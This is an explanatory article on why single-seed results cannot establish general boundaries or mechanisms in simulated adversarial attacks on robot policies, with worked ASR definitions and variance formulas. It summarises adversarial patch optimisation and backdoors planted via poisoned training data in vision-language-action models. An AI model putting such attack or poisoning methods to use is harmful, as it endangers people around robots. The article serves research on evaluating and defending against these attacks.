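# Single-seed results in simulated attacks on robots, and the sweeps needed to claim a general boundary

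## What is a seed in a simulated attack on a robot, and what would a boundary be?

An adversarial attack on a robot is a deliberate change to its surroundings, instructions or training data that makes its controller fail or do something the attacker has chosen. The controller under attack is called the victim policy, and is usually a neural network that has learned which movement to make next. Many recent victims are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers study these attacks mainly in simulation. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the published attacks on VLA models and found that most had never been tested on a physical robot. Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks in four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

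These experiments involve random choices at several points. A computer makes them with a random number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from an arbitrary starting number called the seed. The same code with the same seed should make the same random choices, and a new seed gives another, equally legitimate version of the experiment. *PASA-KV* (2026), an attack on robot policies through their camera images, reports "seed 42" for the patches in its trials on a real arm, so the trials for each attack setting used one patch out of the many that the same procedure could have produced.

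### The steps of an attack experiment

Suppose a simulated robot arm at a kitchen counter is told to put a bowl on a plate. An attacker wants the robot to fail and is allowed to place one printed square, called a patch, on the counter.

The experiment first needs a policy to attack, which researchers either download or train. In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) downloaded three kinds of policy and trained two others that had no public version. Training has a seed, which typically fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the demonstrations. A downloaded policy also has a seed, chosen by whoever trained it. The seed can matter a good deal even without an attack. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a comparison of policies on a low-cost arm, includes a policy trained twice from 100 demonstrations, with different seeds. One copy succeeded in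 6 of 10 attempts, while the other succeeded in none, and in none again on a re-test. Anyone who tested a patch attack on that second copy would record ten failures out of ten, whatever image was on the patch.

The next stage is the attack run, which searches for a patch. An early patch attack, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step to make the policy's predicted movements worse, using random shears and rotations to imitate changes of viewpoint. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made 8,000 such adjustments. For each one, it drew a recorded robot state from each of ten tasks, together with a rotation, a brightness, a contrast and the noise from which the policy builds its action. The search for a single patch therefore used 80,000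 sampled states, all fixed by the seed of the attack run.

Before the test, the researchers lock the patch, meaning they stop changing it. In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for natural-looking tablecloth textures that disrupt a robot. They gave each of four candidate textures ten validation rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task, from start state to success, failure or time limit). They then kept the best candidate and tested it from start states that neither the search nor the selection had used. This separation matters because even four equally good textures will rarely score the same over ten rollouts, so the top score includes some luck.

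Then the robot attempts the task with and without the patch, from the same start states. Liu and colleagues used the first ten official start states of every LIBERO task, which gave 100 rollouts per suite in each condition. As a control, they also tested a patch of random colours. FastWAM, the policy they had optimised their patches on, completed 95.5% of tasks on average without a patch, 62.25% with the random one, and 35.25% and 32.5% with the two optimised ones. More than half of the drop therefore came from having any patch there. *UniTexture* (2026) also compares its attack with the untouched scene and with two harmless textures, on the same tasks and start states. One of these textures is noise from a single random draw, so a control can also depend on a seed.

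A seed affects a rollout through the start state, the simulator and, for many policies, random sampling inside the policy itself. Researchers can remove some of this variation. According to the supplement to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang and colleagues fixed the patch's position in each suite and left it unrotated during evaluation, partly for reproducibility. This makes the count steadier, but the result applies only to those positions. Fixing the seed also does not always fix the outcome. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), a study of small edits to a robot policy, cites a companion study in which 45% to 58% of paired rollouts ended differently when policies were rerun with unchanged weights. An audit in the companion study found that even the first camera images could differ when the seeds and the robot's state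 were the same. The cause is unknown, but one possibility is that simulation on graphics processors does not compute exactly the same result each time.

The last step is to count.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of rollouts in which the attack achieves its stated aim, so it depends on the aim. An untargeted attack only has to make the robot fail. A targeted attack has to produce a particular behaviour, for instance that the arm drops the bowl in the sink. For start state $i$ out of $N$, let $C_i = 1$ if the robot completes the task without the patch, $A_i = 1$ if it completes the task with the patch, and $T_i = 1$ if it does what the attacker wanted with the patch. Each is 0 otherwise. Then

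$$\text{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_i .$$

Clean-conditioned ASR counts only the start states from which the unattacked ("clean") policy succeeded. Xia and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks as

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{\sum_i C_i\,(1 - A_i)}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

Ten invented rollouts in the kitchen show how far the three can diverge.

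| Start states | Without the patch | With the patch | Bowl in the sink, with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | success | success | no |
| 4, 5 | success | failure | yes |
| 6 | success | failure | no |
| 7 | failure | success | no |
| 8, 9, 10 | failure | failure | no |

With the patch, the robot fails six times out of ten, so the untargeted ASR is 60%. Without the patch it fails four times out of ten, so the same formula gives 40% with no attack. Of the six start states where the robot succeeded without the patch, it fails from three when the patch is added, which makes the clean-conditioned ASR 50%. The bowl lands in the sink in two of the ten runs with the patch, a targeted ASR of 20%.

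Published papers report the same kind of figure. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives attack success rates of 23.5% for the VLA model OpenVLA with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a real-robot test in which a printed patch cut success on one task from 72% to 12%. The untargeted attack success rate in that test was 88%, but the robot already failed 28% of the time without the patch.

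Conditioning on clean success helps with this, but it works fully only if the policy would succeed again in a clean rerun. In a control experiment by Xia and colleagues, the policy OpenVLA-OFT completed 18 of 30 clean rollouts on the Object suite, and 20 of 30 with a random, unoptimised natural texture. But 6 of the 18 earlier successes became failures, so the random texture had a clean-conditioned ASR of 33.3% despite doing no net harm. The optimised texture scored 100% on the same 18 start states, and the useful baseline for that score is 33.3% rather than zero.

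Papers also use the name ASR for different measures. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues report three of them in one table under that heading. For attacks meant to stop the robot finishing its task, ASR is one minus the task success rate. For attacks meant to freeze the arm, it is the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. For their own attack, a backdoor (a hidden response that the attacker plants through the training data and later sets off with a trigger), the robot must carry out a specified long sequence of actions. On OpenVLA the averages include 100% for a task-disrupting attack, 95.4% for a freezing attack and 75.35% for the backdoor. These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tests differ and the backdoor's is by far the hardest to pass. An attack that sent the arm flailing in every trial, for example, would score 100% on the task-failure measure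 and 0% on the freezing measure. Li and colleagues also warn that when the aim is disruption, it is hard to tell failures that the attack caused from failures the model would have had anyway.

Other papers measure attack success differently. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tests a wheeled robot, counts trials in which the robot executes the target behaviour after seeing the trigger, and reports clean success separately. *PASA-KV* dropped a whole task from its attack comparison because the clean policy had scored 0 out of 10 on it, which is a coarse way of conditioning on clean success. An ASR is therefore hard to use without its definition and the clean success rate.

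### What a boundary is

So far the patch has had one size, one place on the counter and one viewing angle. A researcher could vary each of these conditions, along with the perturbation budget and, for backdoors, the share of poisoned training data. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, usually written $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ the limit. If $x$ is one combination of conditions and $q(x)$ is the true ASR there, the boundary at level $c$ is the set of conditions at which $q(x)$ crosses $c$, with $c$ chosen in advance, say 50%. The boundary is a size if only patch size varies, and a curve if viewing angle varies too.

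Under this definition, a boundary depends on the measure of success. The invented patch above is over 50% by the untargeted count but under 50% by the targeted one. Locating a boundary also requires data on both sides of it. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) fixed its patches at 50 by 50 pixels in all its experiments, which is sensible for comparing attacks, but results at one size cannot locate a boundary in size. For a boundary to describe an attack method rather than one particular patch, $q(x)$ has to be an average over attack runs.

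Liu and colleagues placed the same patch under the object the robot had to move and at three fixed spots on the table. For FastWAM and one of their two patches, untargeted ASR was 64.75% under the object and between 14.75% and 24% at the other spots, so it crosses 50% somewhere between those placements.

Attack success rate (ASR) can cross 50% more than once as the poisoning rate rises. Li and colleagues trained backdoored models with 2%, 4% and 10% of the training data poisoned. For the policy π0-fast, targeted ASR on the Object suite rose from 21% to 43.3% to 81.1%, which suggests a 50% boundary between 4% and 10%. On the Spatial suite, the same three rates gave 44.4%, 82.2% and 41.1%. Taken literally, these results put one crossing between 2% and 4% and another between 4% and 10%. Either a real reversal or one lucky or unlucky training run could produce that pattern, and one figure per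 rate isn't enough to tell which. Designing a sweep involves choosing which rates to test and how many models to train at each.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Conclusions drawn from an experiment of this kind can differ greatly in how many cases they cover beyond those tested.

1. *An attack exists.* Some patch makes this policy fail from some start state where it otherwise succeeds. This existence claim generalises over nothing, and one seed can be enough for it, provided the failure is not one that an ordinary rerun would also have produced.

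2. *This attack on this policy succeeds at rate p.* The patch and the network's weights stay fixed, and the claim generalises over start states and over the randomness within a rollout.

3. *This attack method succeeds at rate p on policies trained this way.* The patch and the weights are now examples of what a procedure yields. The claim generalises over new attack runs and newly trained victims as well as new rollouts.

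4. *Success stops at this boundary.* The claim generalises over conditions too, including every value between the tested ones. It also has a negative half: beyond the boundary, further attack runs of the same kind would mostly fail.

5. *This mechanism explains why.* The claim covers conditions and policies that nobody has tried, wherever the mechanism is present, and it predicts what would happen if someone removed it.

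Published results often support a claim lower on this list than a quick reading suggests. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, placed stickers bearing the name of the wanted object in simulated homes. Only 59 of 1,199 episodes met their condition that the robot, when not attacked, at least carry the object to its destination. In 40 of those 59, the stickers led the robot to pick up the wrong object. They call the resulting 67.8% an exact figure for that pool and not an estimate of anything broader. It falls just short of a rate for this attack on this policy because it does not extend even to new start states. Xia and colleagues do estimate such a rate. Their average clean-conditioned ASR is 57.9%, with an interval from 51.9% to 63.9% that they describe as conditional on the textures they had selected. The interval does not account for the possibility that a second search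 would find better or worse textures.

To reach a rate for the method, researchers have to repeat the steps that produced the patch and the victim. The phrase "three seeds" does not show that they did. Patil and colleagues average over 50 random start states and three seeds. If the seeds only reshuffle the start states, the result is still a rate for one attack on one policy; if they also retrain the victim, it covers more than one policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies simulated agents navigating a grid, separates retraining the policy from rerunning the attack. It reports its defended policy for three training seeds and, as a separate check, restarts the attack search from five random points in each episode. Across the training seeds, average success under attack was nearly constant (94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%), but success in the worst attacked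 condition ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%. That wider range matters for a boundary claim, which is about the limit of a policy's robustness rather than its average.

Claims about mechanism need a different kind of evidence, because even a precise success rate is compatible with many explanations. Patil and colleagues found one type of policy the easiest to attack and hypothesize that its discrete set of actions is the reason. Pan, Guo and colleagues attack the intermediate steps by which the policy π0.5 generates a movement. They present their study as an analysis of the mechanism in a single architecture and make no general claim about policies of that type.

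## Why can one seed not establish a mechanism or a boundary?

One seed produces one victim and one attack on it. More rollouts give a more precise measure of how well that attack works on that victim, but no information about the victims and attacks that other seeds would produce. Claims about a method, a boundary or a mechanism also cover those other victims and attacks, so one seed cannot establish them.

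### Variation within a run and between runs

Suppose a researcher repeats the kitchen experiment many times, training a new victim and searching for a new patch each time. Let $q_i$ be the true attack success rate of run $i$, meaning the share of successes over an unlimited number of rollouts with that victim and that patch. The mean of these rates, $\mu$, is the success rate of the attack method, and their variance, $\sigma^2$, is the between-run variance.

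In practice the researcher sees only $m$ rollouts from each run. Chance within the run adds a variance of $q_i(1-q_i)/m$, the usual formula for counting heads in $m$ tosses of a coin. Averaged over runs, $q_i(1-q_i)$ equals $\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2$. The mean observed success rate $\hat\mu$ over $k$ independent runs therefore has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{km}.$$

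Extra rollouts per run shrink only the right-hand term, while extra runs shrink both.

The table compares four ways to allocate 1,000 rollouts, assuming $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. With these values, 25% and 75% are both ordinary results for a single run. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and $\mu$.

| Runs | Rollouts per run | Standard error | Standard error by the binomial formula |
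|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The binomial formula, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/1000}$, treats all 1,000 rollouts as independent. This is correct in the last row, where every rollout has its own victim and its own patch. For a single run, the formula gives a standard error about 16 times too small. Cutting that run from 1,000 rollouts to 10 would save 99% of the simulation time and raise the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.29.

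A researcher with one run cannot correct for this, because one run gives no estimate of $\sigma^2$. The usual estimate divides the squared differences between runs by $k-1$, but when $k=1$ there are no differences and the divisor is zero. Suppose the run gives 750 successes in 1,000. That count is equally probable whether every run has a true success rate of 75% or the true rates average 50% across runs and this run's happened to be 75%.

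In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same decomposition to study how far a single training run can mislead. They trained networks to predict a number and its uncertainty, 50 times for each of nine training-set sizes, on six datasets. In the worst case, a single run had a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the 50-run average. For some methods, the variance peaked at intermediate training-set sizes. On a dataset of robot-arm movements, the peak stayed at 500 examples whether they used 20, 30 or 50 repeats. A researcher tracing a boundary across conditions therefore can't assume that $\sigma$ measured under one condition holds under the next.

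### From an uncertain rate to an uncertain boundary

A single seed can be especially misleading near a boundary, where success rates often have the most room to differ between runs. If the average success rate is $\mu$, the variance between runs cannot exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, which it reaches when every run either always succeeds or always fails. The standard deviation can therefore be at most 0.22 when the average is 95%, but up to 0.5 when it is 50%, where researchers often place the boundary. Real values may be far below these limits.

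An error in the measured success rate shifts the estimated boundary by roughly that error divided by the slope of the curve. If success rises by 10 percentage points for each extra centimetre of patch, a run that happens to be 25 points above average puts the boundary about 2.5 centimetres too low. When each patch size has its own single run, the errors differ from size to size and can bend the curve in any direction. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, for example, one type of policy did worse with 100 demonstrations than the general trend would suggest. The paper concludes that, with two seeds at each number of demonstrations, this dip cannot be distinguished from variation between seeds and runs.

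Even the direction of an effect can depend on the training run. *TAVIS* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that can turn a head-mounted camera, compared policies using that camera with policies using a fixed one. In one task, the robot had to wait for a light to turn green. The policy with the head camera succeeded in 65.6% of 96 episodes and the one with the fixed camera in 88.5%, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Two further training runs favoured the head camera, by 3.1 and 36.5 percentage points. The intervals reflected only chance variation between episodes for each trained policy, not differences between training runs. A researcher with only the first run could easily have tried to explain why a moving camera lowers success, an effect that the other two runs did not reproduce.

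Other effects in the same kind of experiment are more consistent across seeds. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) changed scenes before or during a robot's task and ran the same 486 cases on three released copies of a policy, each trained with a different seed. When the change affected what the robot saw, its timing mattered in the same direction for all three copies, but the size of the effect varied by 3 to 4 points, about half the effect. For physical changes, the estimated effect of timing ranged from +0.9 to −5.7 points, and every copy's interval included zero. Testing any one copy would therefore have shown the direction of the visual effect but given a poor estimate of its size.

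### A boundary that five seeds removed

Sahu and Pandey (2026) describe in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* a boundary they had claimed and then withdrew. They studied a computer-use agent, a model that takes in screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The case involves neither a robot nor an attack, but the statistical problem is the same because they drew a conclusion about what a training procedure can never achieve, even though the procedure's outcome is random.

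The paper describes retraining an agent to fix particular mistakes on copies of real websites. On the copy of a job-search site, the agent had to click a filter labelled "Remote" but never did, because it treated the filter as already on. An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 successes out of 14 across four attempts to train the agent to click it. That draft concluded that this was a hard boundary, meaning that training could not repair this kind of mistake and the agent would need outside help at every step.

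Sahu and Pandey then ran one of the training methods with five seeds and tested each resulting copy of the agent on 21 screens from fresh attempts at the task. The copies made the right click on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens, an average of 53%, compared with 5% for the original agent. If all five copies were equally accurate, the binomial formula would give a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between them. The reported standard deviation is 35 points, or 39 with the usual correction for a small sample.

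Four of the five copies produced the click far more often than the original agent did, which is enough to refute the claimed boundary that training cannot produce it. The comparison with the earlier result is not exact, however, because the four attempts behind the 0 out of 14 did not all use the same training method.

With ten runs, the results seemed to fall into two groups, about 60% of them near a success rate of 80% and about 40% near 9%. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. A comparison of fitted models favoured two peaks more clearly. With five runs, the same test gave p = 0.38, so the second peak would have gone unnoticed. If the peaks are real, few runs would land near the average success rate of 53%. Repeating one configuration gave a success rate of 5% the first time and 86% the second.

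This spread also affects how much we can trust the average. For the five seeds, Sahu and Pandey give an interval of 0.44 to 0.63, computed by pooling all 105 outcomes (21 screens for each of five copies). Pooling treats the 21 screens shown to one copy as if they came from 21 separate training runs. Their later interval for the ten runs, around a slightly different kind of average, is 0.19 to 0.81.

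A second claim failed in the same way. In a single run, the agent's success at typing the right text rose from 0.47 to 0.82 as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. A researcher would read a threshold off such a smooth curve. With three draws of training data, the averages at successive sizes were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.24. These averages showed neither the rise nor a threshold.

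To find out where the variation came from, Sahu and Pandey trained the agent on three separately collected batches of data, with eight training seeds for each. On the filter task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the training seed for only about 10%. Roughly another third came from differences between runs that neither explained. Retesting the same trained copy added essentially no variance. The 48% is a rough figure because it comes from only three batches, but it is consistent with another of their checks. When they drew the training sets as subsamples of one batch, the standard deviation halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, and none of the 24 runs scored below 10%, compared with 3 of 10 on separately collected data. A study that varied only the training seed on one fixed batch could therefore have understated the variation.

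The final version of the paper retracts its claim of a boundary and now claims only that training can install the click, but not reliably.

Sahu and Pandey also calculated how such variance would affect comparisons. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42. A true improvement of 7.7 percentage points, the size of one published gain for such agents, would appear with the wrong sign in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. The calculation applies to a comparison of two robot attacks only if their between-run variance is similar, and measuring that variance requires repeated runs.

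### Ten identical runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test across all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Papers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs, or reported the best few of a larger number.

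Both groups used the same algorithm, so a valid test on a random split should give a p-value this small only about once in 600 tries. More likely, the test treated the many points along each learning curve as independent evidence, even though they all come from the same ten runs. This would repeat the error of the binomial formula. The demonstration is therefore a good warning about averages of five runs and about the choice of test, but it doesn't reliably show how often two such groups will differ.

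The ranking of defences can also depend on the seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two methods, RepNoise and BECON, for making a published model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In the main results, which used one seed, RepNoise left the attacker with a less harmful model in two attack settings. The paper reran both settings with three seeds. When the attacker trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON's were 27.47, 24.61 and 24.57. Only the original seed favoured RepNoise. The same was true in the other setting, although the averages there were almost equal, at 32.68 for RepNoise and 33.43 for BECON. The methods differed most clearly in how stable their scores were across seeds, which a single seed could not have shown.

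### Replication and control

To explain why an attack works, a researcher needs controls as well as repeated runs. Each control is a comparison that changes one suspected cause and holds everything else fixed, to rule out other explanations.

An obvious rival explanation for a patch attack's success is that any unfamiliar object in the camera's view disturbs the robot. Han and colleagues tested this with a "clean" patch, a normal-looking image that they had not optimised. It raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5% and π0-FAST's from 14.5% to 20.8%. Their attack, DURA, optimises a natural-looking patch. A version that needs no access to the model's internals raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 86%, which is 62.5 points above the rate with no patch. The clean patch accounts for 16 of those points and the optimisation for the other 46.5.

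The control matters even more for a competing attack in the same comparison. Han and colleagues adapted an older method so that it, too, worked without access to the model's internals, and OpenVLA then failed in 42.3% of rollouts. That is 18.8 points above 23.5% but only 2.8 points above the clean patch's 39.5%, so the adapted attack added little to the clean patch's effect. On the Object suite, it did slightly worse than the clean patch (36% against 38%).

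Han and colleagues conclude that the optimised patch causes the failures, rather than the mere presence of a patch, and for DURA the comparison with a clean patch supports them. That comparison cannot show how much the 86% would change with another search.

It is harder to establish which feature of the victim's design an attack exploits. In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that existing security evaluations of robot policies lack architecture-matched controls. Without these controls, a failure might result from the way the policy generates movements, or only from the tendency of strong perturbations to break neural networks. The policy they attacked, π0.5, starts each movement as random noise and refines it in five steps. Their attack alters the camera image to disturb both those intermediate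 steps and the finished movement. As a control, they ran the same attack on the same policy, with the same 40 rounds of optimisation, and switched off only the part that targets the intermediate steps.

At the largest perturbation Pan and colleagues tested, the full attack and the matched control both cut the robot's success rate by 98 percentage points. Random noise within the same limit did no harm, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the failures. Targeting the intermediate steps made no difference to whether the task failed at this size. At a third of this size, the full attack cut success by 38 points and the control by 17. These are averages over eight seeds, and the full attack caused no drop on two of them, so a single unlucky seed could have hidden the effect. Pan and colleagues chose the strength of the extra term on a separate set of seeds, so that choice did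 not inflate the result.

This is good evidence that targeting the intermediate steps helps an attacker against this copy of π0.5, but it does not show that policies with such steps are more vulnerable than others. Testing that would require pairs of policies trained on the same demonstrations and differing only in how they generate movements, with several training seeds for each design. Patil and colleagues suggest that a discrete set of actions makes a policy easier to attack, and testing this would require the same kind of comparison.

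Careful controls don't make up for missing runs. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) studied a planner that steers a dot through two rooms joined by a door, using a network that predicts the result of each move. Earlier critics had argued that such a planner will struggle when the route to a goal first leads away from the goal. Singh matched 110 pairs of goals by distance, with one goal in the dot's room and the other behind the wall, and fixed the list of 220 episodes before running any. A later check confirmed that a navigator with perfect information could reach every goal. The planner reached 79.1% of the goals in the same room and 40.0% of those behind the wall, a difference of 39.1 points (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸).

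Correcting the scale of the planner's actions, with the same trained network, reduced the difference to 12.7 points. With another trained network, the difference was −6.4 points, which is compatible with no effect. That network came from a corrected training procedure, so more than the seed had changed. It also reached far fewer goals (17.7%, against 59.5% in the original test), and the low success rate could mask a real effect. Singh concludes more narrowly that the original result applied to one trained network and not to the method.

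Replication without controls has the opposite weakness. Sahu and Pandey know fairly well how unreliable their training is, but not why. They suggest that the original agent gave the right click almost no probability, so training had to build it up from nearly nothing. Yet by one of their own measures, the agent gave even less probability to the command to stop, and training installed that command on 97% of test screens. Their preferred explanation for the contrast is that stopping is a single fixed command, while a click needs precise coordinates. Separating the two explanations would require tasks that vary one factor and hold the other constant.

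### When one seed is enough

Retraining a victim takes a lot of compute, and some claims don't require it. The clearest example is the claim that an attack exists, because that claim involves neither $\mu$ nor $\sigma$.

A single run can therefore be stronger evidence against a boundary than for one. One success beyond the boundary refutes the claim that attacks there are impossible, though not the claim that they are rare. The copy that clicked the filter on 81% of screens would alone have refuted Sahu and Pandey's original conclusion. One failed run is less conclusive, particularly when the attacker can try again. If 40% of searches fail, as in the lower peak of that experiment, an attacker who runs three independent searches has a 94% chance of at least one success.

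One seed can also be enough when the claim is about a fixed object. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) defends a single-seed measurement of a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model predicts several words ahead and the large model accepts or rejects them. Acceptance varied little from prompt to prompt and by only 1.6 percentage points across the settings tested, so Verma estimated the uncertainty at about 2 points without running a second seed. Verma does not extend this defence to a 2-point gain from training, or to a claim that a method is stable across runs.

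Contrary to Verma's general rule, small variation within a trial cannot show that variation between seeds is small when each new seed means a new training run. This follows from the variance formula. The speed measurement works for a different reason: the models stay fixed and the prompts vary. The equivalent for a robot attack is the success rate of a specific patch against a specific downloaded policy, which a researcher can measure well with many rollouts and no retraining.

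One run can also be enough when a quantity is already known to vary little between runs. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeated an attack on image classifiers with three seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy under attack was at most 1.2 percentage points for any one classifier and 0.3 for the average. Robot policies can vary just as little without an attack. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) trained each of two policies three times and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO for testing robustness. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.43 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and if the scatter is roughly normal, the true value could plausibly be six times as large. Even that would be under 3 points, so a second run would rarely change a conclusion about a 20-point difference.

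Small differences can also hold across seeds if both designs are compared on the same seed. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two robot-policy designs from scratch with five seeds each. One design led with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, although each design's own score had a standard deviation of more than a point. Any single seed would have given the right order if both designs used it, because their scores tended to rise and fall together. Comparing the leading design's second run (77.2%) with the other's first (79.0%) would have reversed the order.

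These examples justify a single run only for a quantity that someone has already measured over repeated runs. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, for instance, the average was steady across training seeds, but that would have been a poor reason to trust one seed for the worst case.

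## Which random choices have to be repeated?

A researcher has to redraw every random choice that a claim generalises over, and may hold the others fixed. The unit of replication is whatever must be redrawn for a result to count as an independent repeat. For a claim about a way of training robots, that unit is a newly trained victim, so 1,000 rollouts with one victim count as one repeat. An attack experiment involves six kinds of random choice, and the claim determines which ones have to be redrawn.

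| Random choice | Fresh draw | Claims that require fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Victim training | A policy retrained from a new seed | Success rate of an attack method, boundary, mechanism |
| Attack search | A new attack run | Success rate of an attack method, boundary, mechanism |
| Tasks and objects | Tasks and objects outside the tested set | Any claim about tasks in general |
| Start states | New positions for the robot and the objects | Success rate of one attack on one policy, and all broader claims |
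| The policy's own sampling | New random numbers during the rollout | Success rate of one attack on one policy, and all broader claims |
| Simulator and hardware | A rerun, on a second machine if the claim extends beyond the first | Success rate of one attack on one policy, and all broader claims |

Of these draws, an existence claim needs only a few clean reruns of the same start state. A boundary claim can also be narrower than the kind the table covers. Locating the boundary for one downloaded policy requires new attack runs but no retraining.

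### Training the victim

Training a new victim usually takes more compute than repeating any other random choice, so many experiments don't do it. But the victim's seed can affect the result. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated humanoids in two-player games, leaving the victims unchanged. For a sumo game, they had three released victims, trained in the same way from different seeds. The opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attack won only 62% and 45% of games. Testing only the first victim would have made the attack look far more effective than it was on average across the three.

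Even when researchers train several victims, they may attack only one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) introduced VALT, a method for training simulated walking robots to withstand small errors in their sensor readings. For each training method they compared, the researchers trained eight victims from different seeds but attacked only the one with the median performance, to save computing time.

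Using the median keeps one unusually good or bad training run from skewing the comparison, but it also leaves out the bad runs. On Ant, a four-legged robot, typically two of the eight seeds led to a poor policy even without an attack. The median victim can't be either of those two, so the result describes a typical victim. Somebody who trains the robot once has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a worse one.

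In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) instead trained victim policies with many settings, discarded those that performed poorly, and reported the one that did best under attack. This shows what a training method can achieve after careful selection, but it is weaker evidence of what another training run with the same settings would give.

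Running a new seed can also repeat only part of the training. The three training runs in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* all start from one checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained network, so only the last 50,000 steps were repeated with different seeds. If random choices in the earlier training affect the result, success in the worst attacked condition would vary more across complete retrainings than the reported range of 72.5% to 84.2%.

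A study can also test several trained networks without repeating any training run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, the attacked models include four versions of OpenVLA, each trained for and tested on one LIBERO suite. In the paper's main comparison, the new attack succeeded in 89.7% of rollouts on the Object suite and 72.4% on the Spatial suite. Object tasks may be easier to disrupt, or the network trained for them may have come out weaker. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because no network was tested on both suites.

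### Searching for the attack

The seed of the attack run can also matter. At one perturbation size, Pan and colleagues' attack had no effect with two of the eight seeds.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* considers an attacker who sees only the opening frames of a robot's movement and has to design the patch from those. UADA, one of the older attacks in the comparison, had success rates of 21.1%, 53.6%, 57.4% and 46.1% on the Spatial suite with 10, 20, 30 and 40 frames. If the boundary is set at 50%, the rate crosses it twice, and it is lower with 40 frames than with 30.

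Each of these figures comes from 1,000 rollouts and has a binomial standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so random variation between rollouts can hardly explain a fall of 11 points. If each figure came from only a few attack runs, differences between the resulting patches could explain it. If every rollout had its own patch, those differences would largely average out, and the fall would more likely be real. A paper should therefore report the number of attack runs as well as the number of rollouts.

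If a researcher trains five victims and searches once for a patch against each, the five success rates give a fair estimate of the method's average success rate and the uncertainty around it. To tell whether the variation came from the victims or the searches, the researcher must run at least two searches against some of the victims.

### Tasks, objects and start states

Researchers rarely draw tasks at random. They use all ten tasks in a LIBERO suite, and a claim about those ten is valid without new tasks. If the claim is about household manipulation in general, each task is one unit of replication, and a suite supplies ten of them however many rollouts each one gets. Similarly, a patch that works when the robot is carrying a bowl has been tested on one object, even if the bowl appeared in 500 places.

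Start states are easy to redraw, and their effect on the results depends on how the new ones are generated. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, generated new start states for LIBERO with the program that had produced the official ones. They ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies, and each policy's success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

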